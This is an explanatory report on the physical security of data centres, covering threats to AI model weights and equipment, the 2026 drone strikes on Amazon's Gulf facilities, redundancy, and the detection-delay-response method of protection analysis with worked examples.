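# Physical security of data centres: fences, guards and the removal of humans from operations

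## What has to be protected in a data centre, and from whom?

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Most banks, websites and government departments depend on several. The largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and can hold tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment on one site. Physical security protects data centres from intruders, dishonest staff and, lately, drones. It overlaps with cybersecurity, because a person who can touch a machine can often get at its data, but its tools are fences, locks, sensors, guards, and rules about who may enter which room.

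Concern about physical security has grown quickly. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024 and ahead of ransomware, though the survey measured concern rather than attacks.

### The site and the people on it

From the road, a data centre looks like a very large warehouse without windows. An Axios reporter who toured a campus under construction in Northern Virginia saw several electricity substations and counted almost 40 diesel generators attached to a single building (*What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), an older data centre might have filled 100,000 to 300,000 square feet of one building in a city, whereas an AI campus can have millions of square feet spread over hundreds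 or thousands of acres. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of the site's construction and computing equipment at $32 billion, and its demand for electricity at about that of Seattle.

The basic unit inside a data centre is the rack, a cabinet of servers a little over two metres tall. The engineer who showed Axios around valued one AI rack at about $1 million. According to Technically, a site that explains computing to newcomers, the room that holds the racks, called a data hall, can contain hundreds of them, and one building can contain several halls.

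Everything else on the campus exists to keep the data halls running. Transformers step down the high-voltage electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, provides power for the first moments, and diesel generators then provide it for longer. ServeTheHome describes this sequence at a data centre run by Equinix. Cooling matters almost as much as power. An AI rack can draw over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary one, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips and carry the heat to large chillers outdoors. Epoch AI points out that anyone can recognise those chillers on satellite images, which makes a big site very hard to hide.

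Data enters and leaves through fibre-optic cables, and telecoms companies connect their networks to the customers' networks in a space called a meet-me room. Staff in a control room monitor the building control systems, the computers that run power, cooling, doors and fire suppression.

Outsiders rarely see any of this. Some companies refused to give the Axios reporter a tour, and most keep visitors out of the server halls. But many people go in on an ordinary day: technicians who replace failed parts, contractors who service the chillers and generators, telecoms engineers, cleaners, guards, and at some sites customers who own the equipment in the racks. Construction crews add many more, since a campus often opens one building while the next is going up. Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. They come from many firms, and Epoch AI's researchers think it is hard to vet them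 all.

### Four kinds of harm

A thief can steal hardware or copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished AI model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Nvidia's standalone H100 and H200 chips as portable enough to smuggle, and Cerebras's much larger processors as far harder to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that training a leading model takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, but whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The size of the weights, which fill terabytes, helps the defender. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, and a transfer of that size is harder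 to conceal.

Covert tampering alters equipment or models without removing anything. IAPS, a policy institute, includes equipment modified before it reaches the site, whether computers or power and cooling gear. The Foundation for American Innovation adds the poisoning of a training run, which is interference that spoils the model during training. The victim may not find out for a long time. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) argued in a talk on data centre security that well-hidden sabotage might have only a gradual effect at first, so that a developer keeps spending money on a model that underperforms for no visible reason.

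A temporary disruption is an outage in which power, cooling or communications fail and service returns after repairs. Destruction leaves no equipment to restart. In March 2021, a fire destroyed one of the four data centres on the Strasbourg campus of the French cloud company OVHcloud and damaged another.

How much disrupting a data centre differs from destroying it depends on how long replacement parts take to arrive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report claiming that one kind of attack could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, and predicting longer waits for generators and transformers from China. The details of the attack are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the estimate, but the general point is reasonable, because even undamaged chips can't be used while the data centre waits for a transformer.

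Sabotage usually means deliberate damage or disruption, as distinct from theft of data or equipment. Tampering can be a form of sabotage or a step towards theft, depending on its purpose.

These harms call for different defences. Someone who wants the weights has to reach them and then get them out, so a defender concerned with secrecy concentrates on who enters the data hall, what they carry, which machines they touch, and what leaves over the network. Power cuts matter less to this defender because they reveal no secrets. A defender concerned with continuity has a larger area to protect, because an attacker may not need to enter the data hall. Brookings notes that the loss of cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline, and much of that equipment is outdoors. In *Data centre security* (2023), the British government's advice to owners, the National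 Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the National Cyber Security Centre ask whether the plant rooms are protected against sabotage, whether communications enter by physically separate routes, and whether the site has diverse power supplies.

Secrecy and continuity can also conflict. An engineer who needs an escort and a search before touching a machine will take longer to repair it. At the strictest of the security levels that RAND proposes, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design that protects the confidentiality and integrity of a model, and accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access in exchange.

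### The attackers

Vandals are at the bottom of the scale. They act on impulse, and an ordinary fence mostly deters them. Thieves plan more, but they want something they can sell and will generally go elsewhere if the job looks difficult. Activists want to attract attention or stop a project, and they may be willing to be seen and arrested, so cameras are a weak deterrent. Terrorists aim for destruction and may accept their own deaths. Organised criminals have money and patience, and can pay for skills or access they lack.

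Insiders fit the scale badly because they are set apart by where they start rather than what they can do. An insider here is anyone with legitimate access, including contractors, cleaners and guards, though NPSA uses the word only for a person who exploits that access or intends to. A cleaner with a badge is already past the fence, the reception desk and several doors. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same tier as terrorist organisations and well-known criminal hacking groups. It acknowledges that these attackers have little in common, and groups them because robust defences against each need a comparable investment.

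State agents have far greater resources. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most secure AI sites, describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. States also use the other people on the list. NPSA warns that recruiting insiders is an attractive option for hostile actors, so a contractor arriving for a shift may be working for a foreign government.

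Armed forces are the most capable attackers. RAND's list of 38 ways to obtain AI model weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, but an army that only wants to stop a data centre from working has no reason to send anyone inside. British guidance from 2023 rated disruptive attacks as less likely than attacks on data. Three years later, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, so that assessment may need revising, at least for sites within reach of a war.

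RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank defences by the ability of the attackers they are meant to stop. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professionals looking for an easy opportunity. SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Physical measures become stricter at higher levels, from guards and authorised entry at SL2, to regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices at SL3, to supervision of everyone who enters at SL5, a level that RAND considered out of reach in 2024. But RAND designed the levels to address the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and left the integrity and availability of models out of scope. RAND's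 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the scheme to research ideas, where the concern is again theft. A high security level is therefore a better guide to how well a model is protected from theft than to whether the data centre would keep running.

### Redundancy, and why a training run gets less from it

The standard protection against an outage is redundancy, which means having more equipment than the site needs. Engineers write N for the number of units needed. In an example from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, a site that needs ten transformers buys eleven under "N+1" and twenty under "2N".

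Cloud companies apply the idea to whole sites. They divide a region into availability zones, separate sites that back each other up, so that a customer can run the same service in two or three of them. This suits web services very well because each visitor's request is a small job, largely independent of the rest. If one site fails, the other sites can answer instead, provided they hold a copy of the data and have spare capacity.

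If three sites each work 99% of the time and fail independently, a service that needs only one of them is down only when all three fail together, which happens with probability 0.01³, or about half a minute a year. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is reasonable for broken pumps but not for an enemy who attacks several sites on the same night. In the 2026 strikes, two of the three zones in Amazon's United Arab Emirates region failed at once, according to the security blog flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*.

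In a long training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so none of them can get far without the rest. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design in which each data centre operates as a single cluster, with hundreds of thousands of chips on one network. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a copy kept elsewhere can preserve months of work if there is an outage. To continue the run, though, they need another cluster of similar size, and one that expensive is unlikely to be idle. One spare site adds a tenth to the bill for a web service spread over ten sites, whereas a full spare for a run that fills a $32 billion campus would cost another $32 billion.

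More sites do not help if the training run needs all of them. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training now takes multiple data centres, and it has built a dedicated fibre network to join them. If a job needs all of the same three sites, each working 99% of the time, it can run only 0.99³ of the time. It is then stopped for about eleven days a year, compared with fewer than four for a job on a single site. How common such spread-out runs will become is uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess was that training in one place would remain the norm for about two years, which avoids this problem but leaves everything on one campus.

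Some operators have also decided that AI chips need less backup power than other computers. Microsoft says that at one AI site with a very reliable grid connection, it could forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its AI chips and still expect power 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. The savings are large, so the decision makes commercial sense. But grid reliability figures normally reflect storms and equipment faults, so they are a poor guide to the risk of someone deliberately cutting the supply.

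### People as protection and as risk

Equipment does not deal with all of this by itself. Someone has to notice the cut fence or the stranger in the corridor, and someone has to go there. NPSA tells owners that their people are their biggest advantage against crime, unlawful protest and terrorism, and *Data centre security* covers whether a site has enough guards and engineers to keep up a response. Repairs can also depend on people. In October 2021 a misconfigured piece of network equipment took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for more than six hours. The outage lasted that long partly because engineers had to travel to the data centres to fix it.

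But all of these people need access, which they could also use to cause harm. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about what to do. Some insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The British guidance describes the workforce both as "force multipliers" for security and as "a point of vulnerability".

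Removing staff from a data centre would remove some possible saboteurs, but also some of the people who might have caught one. This may well be worthwhile if the operator's main fear is the theft of a model, but an operator who mainly fears an outage has to work out who would restart the pumps.

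## How often are data centres physically attacked, and what happened?

Very few physical attacks on data centres were recorded before 2026. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, counted five reported cases of sabotage or equipment theft between 2006 and 2016. By comparison, it put the number of significant data breaches from cyberattacks in the first half of 2023 alone at dozens, "almost hundreds". Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies the reliability of data centres, had recorded no outages caused by sabotage in 27 years of collecting reports of abnormal incidents, according to its report *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021).

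The two figures are compatible, since someone can steal a few servers without causing an outage, but both are incomplete. Mission Critical's count covers only reported cases, and an operator that sells reliability has little reason to publicise a break-in. Uptime's records attribute many outages to human error, and Ascierto and Traver acknowledge that unauthorised actions could have caused some of these. If a technician shuts off a pump out of spite, the log entry will look much like one for a mistake unless somebody asks about motive. Covert tampering may cause no outage at all. The counts are therefore a poor guide to quiet sabotage by insiders, though a better one to bombs and arson, which are hard to hide.

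Neither count comes with a denominator (the number of sites and years covered), which makes a zero hard to interpret. If the yearly chance of an attack on any one site is p, the chance of seeing none in n site-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Suppose, for illustration, that Uptime's records covered 1,000 sites for the full 27 years, or 27,000 site-years. There would then be a 5% chance of recording no attacks if the true rate were one per 9,000 site-years, which is about one attack a year in a world with 9,000 data centres. A record of no attacks on this scale would therefore be good evidence against frequent open sabotage, but compatible with an attack somewhere in the world every year or two.

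Ascierto and Traver called the lack of incidents "a sign of success", but also judged physical breaches likelier than ever before. The lack of incidents doesn't establish either claim, because one would also expect it if hardly anybody had tried. They based their warning of growing danger on other evidence, including attacks on network equipment by people hostile to 5G, and a January 2021 message on the social network Parler about how unfortunate it would be if someone with explosives training visited Amazon's data centres. Their judgement about hostility held up fairly well, as the FBI arrested a man who had been planning to bomb an Amazon data centre a month after the report came out.

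### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and several Gulf states. The armed forces of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) counted 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. On 1 March something hit a UAE data centre belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators while they worked. About 60 AWS services in the region failed.

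On the evening of 2 March, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported for the Associated Press that, according to AWS, the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, led to water damage from fighting the fires.

Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article, summarises an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks were out of service and another five were affected. Water got into the rooms and the cooling failed. This account is third-hand, and it contradicts AWS's public statement by describing the second UAE hit as indirect, so it deserves some caution. If the numbers are right, the strike disabled only a small share of the racks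 that a large data centre holds, and the long outage would have had more to do with the building, the power and the cooling than with the servers.

The effects on daily life in the Gulf were considerable. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) says that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and two payment companies all reported significant outages. Careem, an app that millions of UAE residents use for taxis and food deliveries, also went down. Christian, an analyst at the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, writes of "regional and global disruptions", whereas Chan called the disruption localised and limited compared with the software faults that have sometimes taken AWS down worldwide. All of Christian's examples are from the Gulf, so Chan's description seems more accurate for the rest of the world.

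The backup arrangements failed because the zones were too close together. AWS keeps the availability zones of a region within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can pass between them with little delay. That distance is enough to protect against a fire or a local power cut, but not against a country launching hundreds of drones. With two of the three UAE zones out of action, spreading a service across zones was not enough. The customers who did best had copies in another region or could make them quickly. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full return to service the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not do this because the law required them to keep their data inside the country. Christian describes them as having to wait out the downtime.

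On 23 March AWS acknowledged another disruption in Bahrain and linked it to drone activity in the area. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) noted that the company did not confirm any direct damage to its buildings. According to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), AWS's status page did not list the disruption as a new event and still showed an update from 3 March. Little is publicly known about the episode, which may have been a new strike, a precaution or a knock-on effect of the first strike.

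In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region became unavailable, according to an AWS status update reported in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). AWS had been urging customers to move out since the first zone failed in March, and most had done so by then.

AWS said at first that recovery would take a day or more. That evening, when it first blamed drones, it warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

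| Date (2026) | What AWS told customers about recovery | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to reconnect the first zone, once the power was back on | 404 Media |
| 2 March, morning | At least a day | 404 Media |
| 2 March, evening | "Prolonged", because of the physical damage | Bloomberg Law |
| 30 April | Several more months | Centrum.cz |
| 15 September | Unable to restore access to Bahrain or to one of the three UAE zones | Khaleej Times |

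In its September statement, AWS said that it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time, and that it could not restore anything stored only in the first UAE zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) calls this permanent data loss. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". It was still working to recover the other two UAE zones and replace the damaged infrastructure, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In late October, almost eight months after the first strike, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) still described both regions as only partly working or not working at all, so it is not yet known how long a full recovery takes.

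### Did Iran mean to hit them?

Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that the strike on Amazon's data centre in Bahrain was deliberate and was meant to establish what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on this, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed responsibility for the strikes, said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including an AI model that it uses for intelligence. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

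These claims are weak evidence on their own, because a government whose drones have set fire to a commercial building has an interest in calling it a military target. The pattern of damage in the UAE is stronger evidence that the attacks were deliberate. Drones directly hit two buildings of the same company, in zones that AWS keeps apart, which is unlikely to happen by chance even with 540 drones. In late March the Guards also published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including US technology firms, which fits a deliberate policy. The physical evidence is weaker in Bahrain, the one place that Fars named. AWS says only that a drone struck nearby, and that drone could have been aimed at the data centre and missed, or meant for something else.

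Another Iranian claim is even harder to assess. On 21 July, after a June agreement to end the war had given way to new exchanges of fire, the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported no immediate comment from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States, and no independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* later reported the strike as fact but the destruction only as a claim. The Bahrain region had been offline since April, so customers could not have tested the claim by checking whether their services were running.

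Kahn writes that the event is believed to be the first time anyone has deliberately targeted data centres from the air. Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major US technology company, a claim repeated in The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. The Reuters claim is safer because the intent is uncertain, and the claim holds whatever the drones were aimed at.

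### Threats, plots and an attack on a person

Outside the war, the best-documented case is a foiled plot. In January 2021 Seth Aaron Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, told a confidential FBI source that he planned to blow up an Amazon data centre. The source introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. In April Pendley picked up inert devices that he believed were bombs, and was arrested just after loading them into his car. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

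Pendley believed that the FBI and the CIA used the servers in Virginia, and he hoped to provoke a crackdown that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship. He also thought that one successful attack could "kill off about 70% of the internet". The Gulf strikes suggest that he greatly overestimated the effect, since damage to three facilities caused serious trouble in two countries and very little anywhere else.

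The case proves that at least one person was willing to bomb a data centre, but not that he could have done it, since his explosives came from the government. It is also limited evidence about security, because the site's fences and guards never had to stop him. Police informants tend to catch people who talk, so the known plots may not resemble those of more careful people.

Threats are far more common than plots and much harder to interpret. The Parler message was a threat of sorts, but no one has reported that its author did anything more. Threats from states deserve more attention because states have the means to carry them out. In October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned of a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries in the region that help AI companies which, in Iran's view, support military action against it. Iran had already damaged several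 Amazon sites by then, and EnterpriseAM treats the warning as a real danger to investment. Even so, analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had continued without broad stoppages, though insurance had become much more expensive.

In Indianapolis in 2026, someone shot at the home of an official who had backed a local data centre. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) presents the shooting as a sign of tension over the rapid construction of AI infrastructure. This interpretation is plausible, but it comes from journalists, not a court. If it is correct, the attacker wanted to influence a decision about whether to build, which is closer to intimidating politicians than to sabotage. The shooting should not be counted as an attack on a data centre, and a data centre's own security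 would not have covered the official's home. Still, a company that announces a controversial project has some reason to consider the safety of people who publicly support it.

### Attacks on the power supply and other infrastructure

The nearest thing to sabotage of an American data centre in 2026 was an alleged attack on a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that belongs to the utility SRP and serves data centres in a nearby business park. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of breaking into the substation on 21 June and trying to install an explosive device. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports that he burned himself in the attempt and called the emergency services. The explosion and fire caused $150,000 in damage. In October a grand jury indicted him on five felony charges, including arson and burglary, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027. These are allegations, and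 the charges don't establish that he chose the substation because of the data centres.

In a much more serious substation attack in April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at Metcalf, near San José, California. The utility PG&E rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days and the damage came to about $15 million, a hundred times the figure in Mesa. The attack led the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US transmission grid, to order a mandatory physical security standard in 2014. Owners now have to identify the substations whose loss would most harm the grid, assess the threats to them, and plan how to protect them.

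The Metcalf attack showed that a grid with spare routes can lose a large substation and keep most customers supplied. A single data centre campus usually has fewer routes, so it depends more on its own generators and on how long their fuel lasts. Sites that leave out generators for their AI chips to save money, as Microsoft has at one location, would be more exposed if a repair took weeks. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators are building their own substations. This gives them more control over the equipment, but they also have to guard it.

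Europe has had attacks on comparable infrastructure too. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reported that German police arrested a suspect in September 2026 over a series of attacks on power distribution systems around the country. On 23 September, arsonists attacked a ground station in Poland belonging to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The investigation spread as far as Turkey, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. Neither case involved a data centre, but both are evidence that some people are willing to attack the services that data centres rely on.

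### What operators fear

Data centre operators have become more worried about threats from people. In *The New Front Line*, AFCOM's own account of its latest annual survey, Kleyman (2026) reports that human threats were the top concern for the first time in ten years. About 61% of respondents to the survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, ranked them among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

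This is probably the same 61% that the American Security Project attributes to "physical security", but AFCOM's category covers human threats "internal or external", so it could include an administrator who misuses a password from home. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so people could evidently choose several concerns, and the 61% did not necessarily consider human threats the biggest danger. The lead over ransomware is also smaller than the margin of error that each figure would have in a random sample of 500 people, which is about four percentage points.

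The drone strikes probably had little effect on the survey result. Kleyman's article appeared on 19 March, less than three weeks after the first strike, so AFCOM must have collected most or all of the answers before the strikes began. Respondents may have been thinking of the growing value of their equipment, local protests or the number of contractors on site.

Worries like these influence budgets, but news coverage, higher server prices or sales pitches can increase them even if attacks become no more frequent. Bloomberg Government quotes an executive at Salute, which sells security services to data centres, on "an incredible uptick" in enquiries. He is well placed to judge demand, but demand also reflects concern, not necessarily the number of attacks.

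Kleyman's figures on behaviour are more informative. Within the past one to two years, 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements, most commonly by improving surveillance, vetting vendors and contractors more strictly, and strengthening perimeters and access controls. The survey also asked about some actual events, and 15% reported outages directly tied to supply-chain delays. Asking respondents anonymously about break-ins and suspected sabotage would reveal more about how often attacks happen than any ranking of concerns.

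## How do fences, sensors, doors and a response force stop an intruder?

Many operators in AFCOM's survey had recently strengthened their perimeters, but a fence alone stops few determined intruders. It slows them down, which helps only if somebody notices and reaches them before they finish. Engineers protecting nuclear plants developed a method for analysing this timing, and it applies quite well to data centres.

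An early report by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear laboratory, listed detection, delay, response and deterrence as the four things a protection system has to provide. According to IBM's *データセンター・セキュリティーとは*, a Japanese introduction to data centre security, many operators follow the Open Compute Project, a non-profit that shares data centre designs, in pursuing the same four aims.

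Deterrence means that an attacker looks at the site and gives up. It may well prevent more attacks than anything else, but nobody can tell how many. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, leave it out of their calculations because it is impossible or extremely difficult to measure. They also warn against crediting deterrence when nobody has challenged a system. The sparse record of attacks on data centres presents the same problem.

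Whitehead and colleagues count an intruder as detected only once a sensor has raised an alarm, the alarm has reached a screen and a person has judged it to be real. *PPS Design* (2025), a National Nuclear Security Administration training course on protecting research reactors, calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that the sensor reacts by the probability that the operator assesses the alarm correctly. If a sensor reacts to 95% of intruders but the operator dismisses four in ten genuine alarms as foxes, the site detects only 57% of intruders.

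Operators dismiss alarms when most of them aren't caused by intruders. A site can reduce these nuisance alarms by sounding the alarm only when two different kinds of sensor react at about the same time. Suppose each sensor produces two nuisance alarms an hour, at random, and the system waits one minute for a match. The formula in the Sandia manual gives (1/60) × 2 × 2 nuisance alarms an hour for the pair, or one every 15 hours. But the pair also misses more intruders than a single sensor would. If each sensor independently reacts to 90% of intruders, both react to only 81%.

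Delay is the time that barriers add to an intruder's progress after detection. Slowing the intruder before detection does not help the defenders, because nobody is on the way yet. The response force, the people who go to an alarm and can stop an intruder, must first reach the right place in sufficient numbers, which Sandia calls interruption. They must then defeat the intruder, which it calls neutralisation.

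### From the road to the rack

The outermost layer is set-back, the open ground between the public road and the building. It takes only seconds to cross, but anyone on it is easy to see, and the distance weakens the blast from an explosion at the boundary. Whitehead and colleagues recommend placing outdoor sensors in an isolated clear zone, because vegetation, wildlife and weather affect how well the sensors work.

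A fence delays an intruder less than its appearance suggests. In an exercise used by Snell (2014), who teaches the Sandia method, a well-equipped attacker needs 260 seconds to reach and damage a pump in a nuclear plant. The fence and the open ground behind it account for 10 of those seconds, and one door and one inner wall account for 190. The figures are for teaching, and a real site would have to test its own barriers. A fence is useful mainly because it separates people who wander in by accident from deliberate intruders and gives the sensors a line to cover.

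Vehicle barriers delay intruders without detecting them. They keep a lorry away from the building, so an intruder has to continue on foot with whatever they can carry. Sensors and cameras add no delay. Sensors, which can be on the fence, underground or freestanding, raise the alarm, and cameras mainly help the operator decide whether it is genuine and how many people are there.

The building shell is usually the first layer that adds much delay, and how much depends on its openings. Whitehead and colleagues call for balanced protection, in which every route through a layer is about equally hard. A thick concrete wall is wasted if its door is flimsy, and so is a vault door in a thin partition. They don't expect perfect balance, because walls often have to be much stronger for structural reasons than security requires. When Snell simplifies a site for analysis, he gives each layer the lowest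 chance of detection and the shortest delay found anywhere in it, even if those belong to different doors.

Data centres have more openings than most buildings because of their cooling. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends grilles on any duct large enough for a person, and mesh on smaller ducts if someone could pass material through them out of a secure area. It also suggests locking and monitoring the covers of underground cable chambers, which owners often overlook.

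Inside the entrance, many high-security sites have a mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors that admits one authorised person at a time. It slows intruders a little, but its main purpose is to catch anyone who follows an employee in or borrows a badge. The Sandia manual judges entry controls by how many people they let through per hour, how often they accept an impostor and how often they reject someone genuine. Strict controls can delay legitimate people. At a site with 1,000 entries a day, a false rejection rate of 1% leaves ten of them a day waiting for a guard's help.

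People are checked again at the door to the data hall, which fewer of them are allowed to enter. In a shared data centre, the operator often secures the site and building, while the customer has to make sure that the hall has adequate controls. *Data centre security* suggests that customers discuss adding their own detection for a hall, a room or a single rack. *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, suggests asking for adjacent racks, so that access is easier to control and fewer cables run across the building.

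A locked rack is the last layer. Its lock delays an intruder much less than a wall would, but a sensor on its door can reveal that an authorised person has opened the wrong rack, which a fence cannot do.

The mantrap and the data hall door do not protect power and cooling equipment outdoors. An operator who cares about continuity has to repeat the analysis for the chillers and transformers, and will often find that they need their own enclosure and sensors.

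### Timely detection

To judge all these layers together, Whitehead and colleagues combine delay and detection in a measure they call timely detection. An alarm counts only if the barriers still ahead of the intruder will hold for longer than the response force needs to arrive. The last place where this is true is the critical detection point. Checking only that the total delay exceeds the response time is a mistake, because nobody may notice the intruder until the last door. Calculating only the chance of detecting the intruder somewhere is also a mistake, because the alarm may come too late.

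Snell writes the effectiveness of the whole system as

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

where P(I) is the probability of interrupting the intruder in time and P(N) is the probability of stopping the intruder once that has happened. If the layers up to the critical detection point detect with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₖ, then

P(I) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₖ)

which is one minus the chance that every useful sensor misses.

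A hypothetical site has sensors at the fence, the building entrance and the data hall door. The response force needs 300 seconds from the alarm, including the time the operator takes to check it. The table gives the delay an intruder still faces after triggering each sensor, first for the original site and then after the operator installs another locked door inside the data hall, which adds 90 seconds.

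| Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay left, original site | Delay left, with the extra door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 360 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Building entrance | 0.7 | 240 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Data hall door | 0.9 | 90 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Chance of interruption if response takes 300 seconds | | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Chance of interruption if response takes 900 seconds | | 0 | 0 |

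On the original site, the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1), or 98.5%. However, only an alarm at the fence leaves more than 300 seconds, so the chance of interruption is 50%, and nearly half of all intruders would set off an alarm and still finish.

The extra door does not detect intruders, but it raises the chance of interruption to 1 − (0.5 × 0.3), or 0.85, because an alarm at the building entrance now comes early enough for the response force to arrive in time. A taller fence that added the same 90 seconds would not help if the sensor triggered only after the intruder had climbed over, and neither would a perfect sensor on the data hall door. The operator could also reach 0.85 without building work if the response force arrived in under 240 seconds.

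Now suppose the site relies on police who need 15 minutes (900 seconds) to arrive. No alarm leaves that much time, even with the extra door, so the chance of interruption is zero. For just the fence alarm to give the police enough time, the original site would need more than nine more minutes of delay, six times what the new door provides. The site's cameras might still help to convict the intruder, and the police might catch a thief leaving with equipment. A saboteur only has to get in, which is why Whitehead and colleagues treat sabotage as the harder case at a nuclear power plant.

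A few seconds can make a large difference in this method. In Snell's exercise with the pump, a sensor with a 0.7 chance of detecting the intruder leaves 105 seconds for a response that takes 120. Detection at that point comes too late, so the sensor is left out of the calculation and the chance of interruption is 0.71. If the response were 20 seconds faster, the sensor would be included and the chance would rise to 0.91.

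This sharp cut-off is artificial, because no response force takes exactly 300 seconds every time. Snell also teaches a version that gives each alarm a probability of leading to an interruption, which is about one half when the remaining delay roughly equals the response time. The improved site has a margin of only 30 seconds at the building entrance. If the response force arrived in time for half of the alarms there, the chance of interruption would fall from 0.85 to 0.675. An operator should therefore aim for a comfortable margin.

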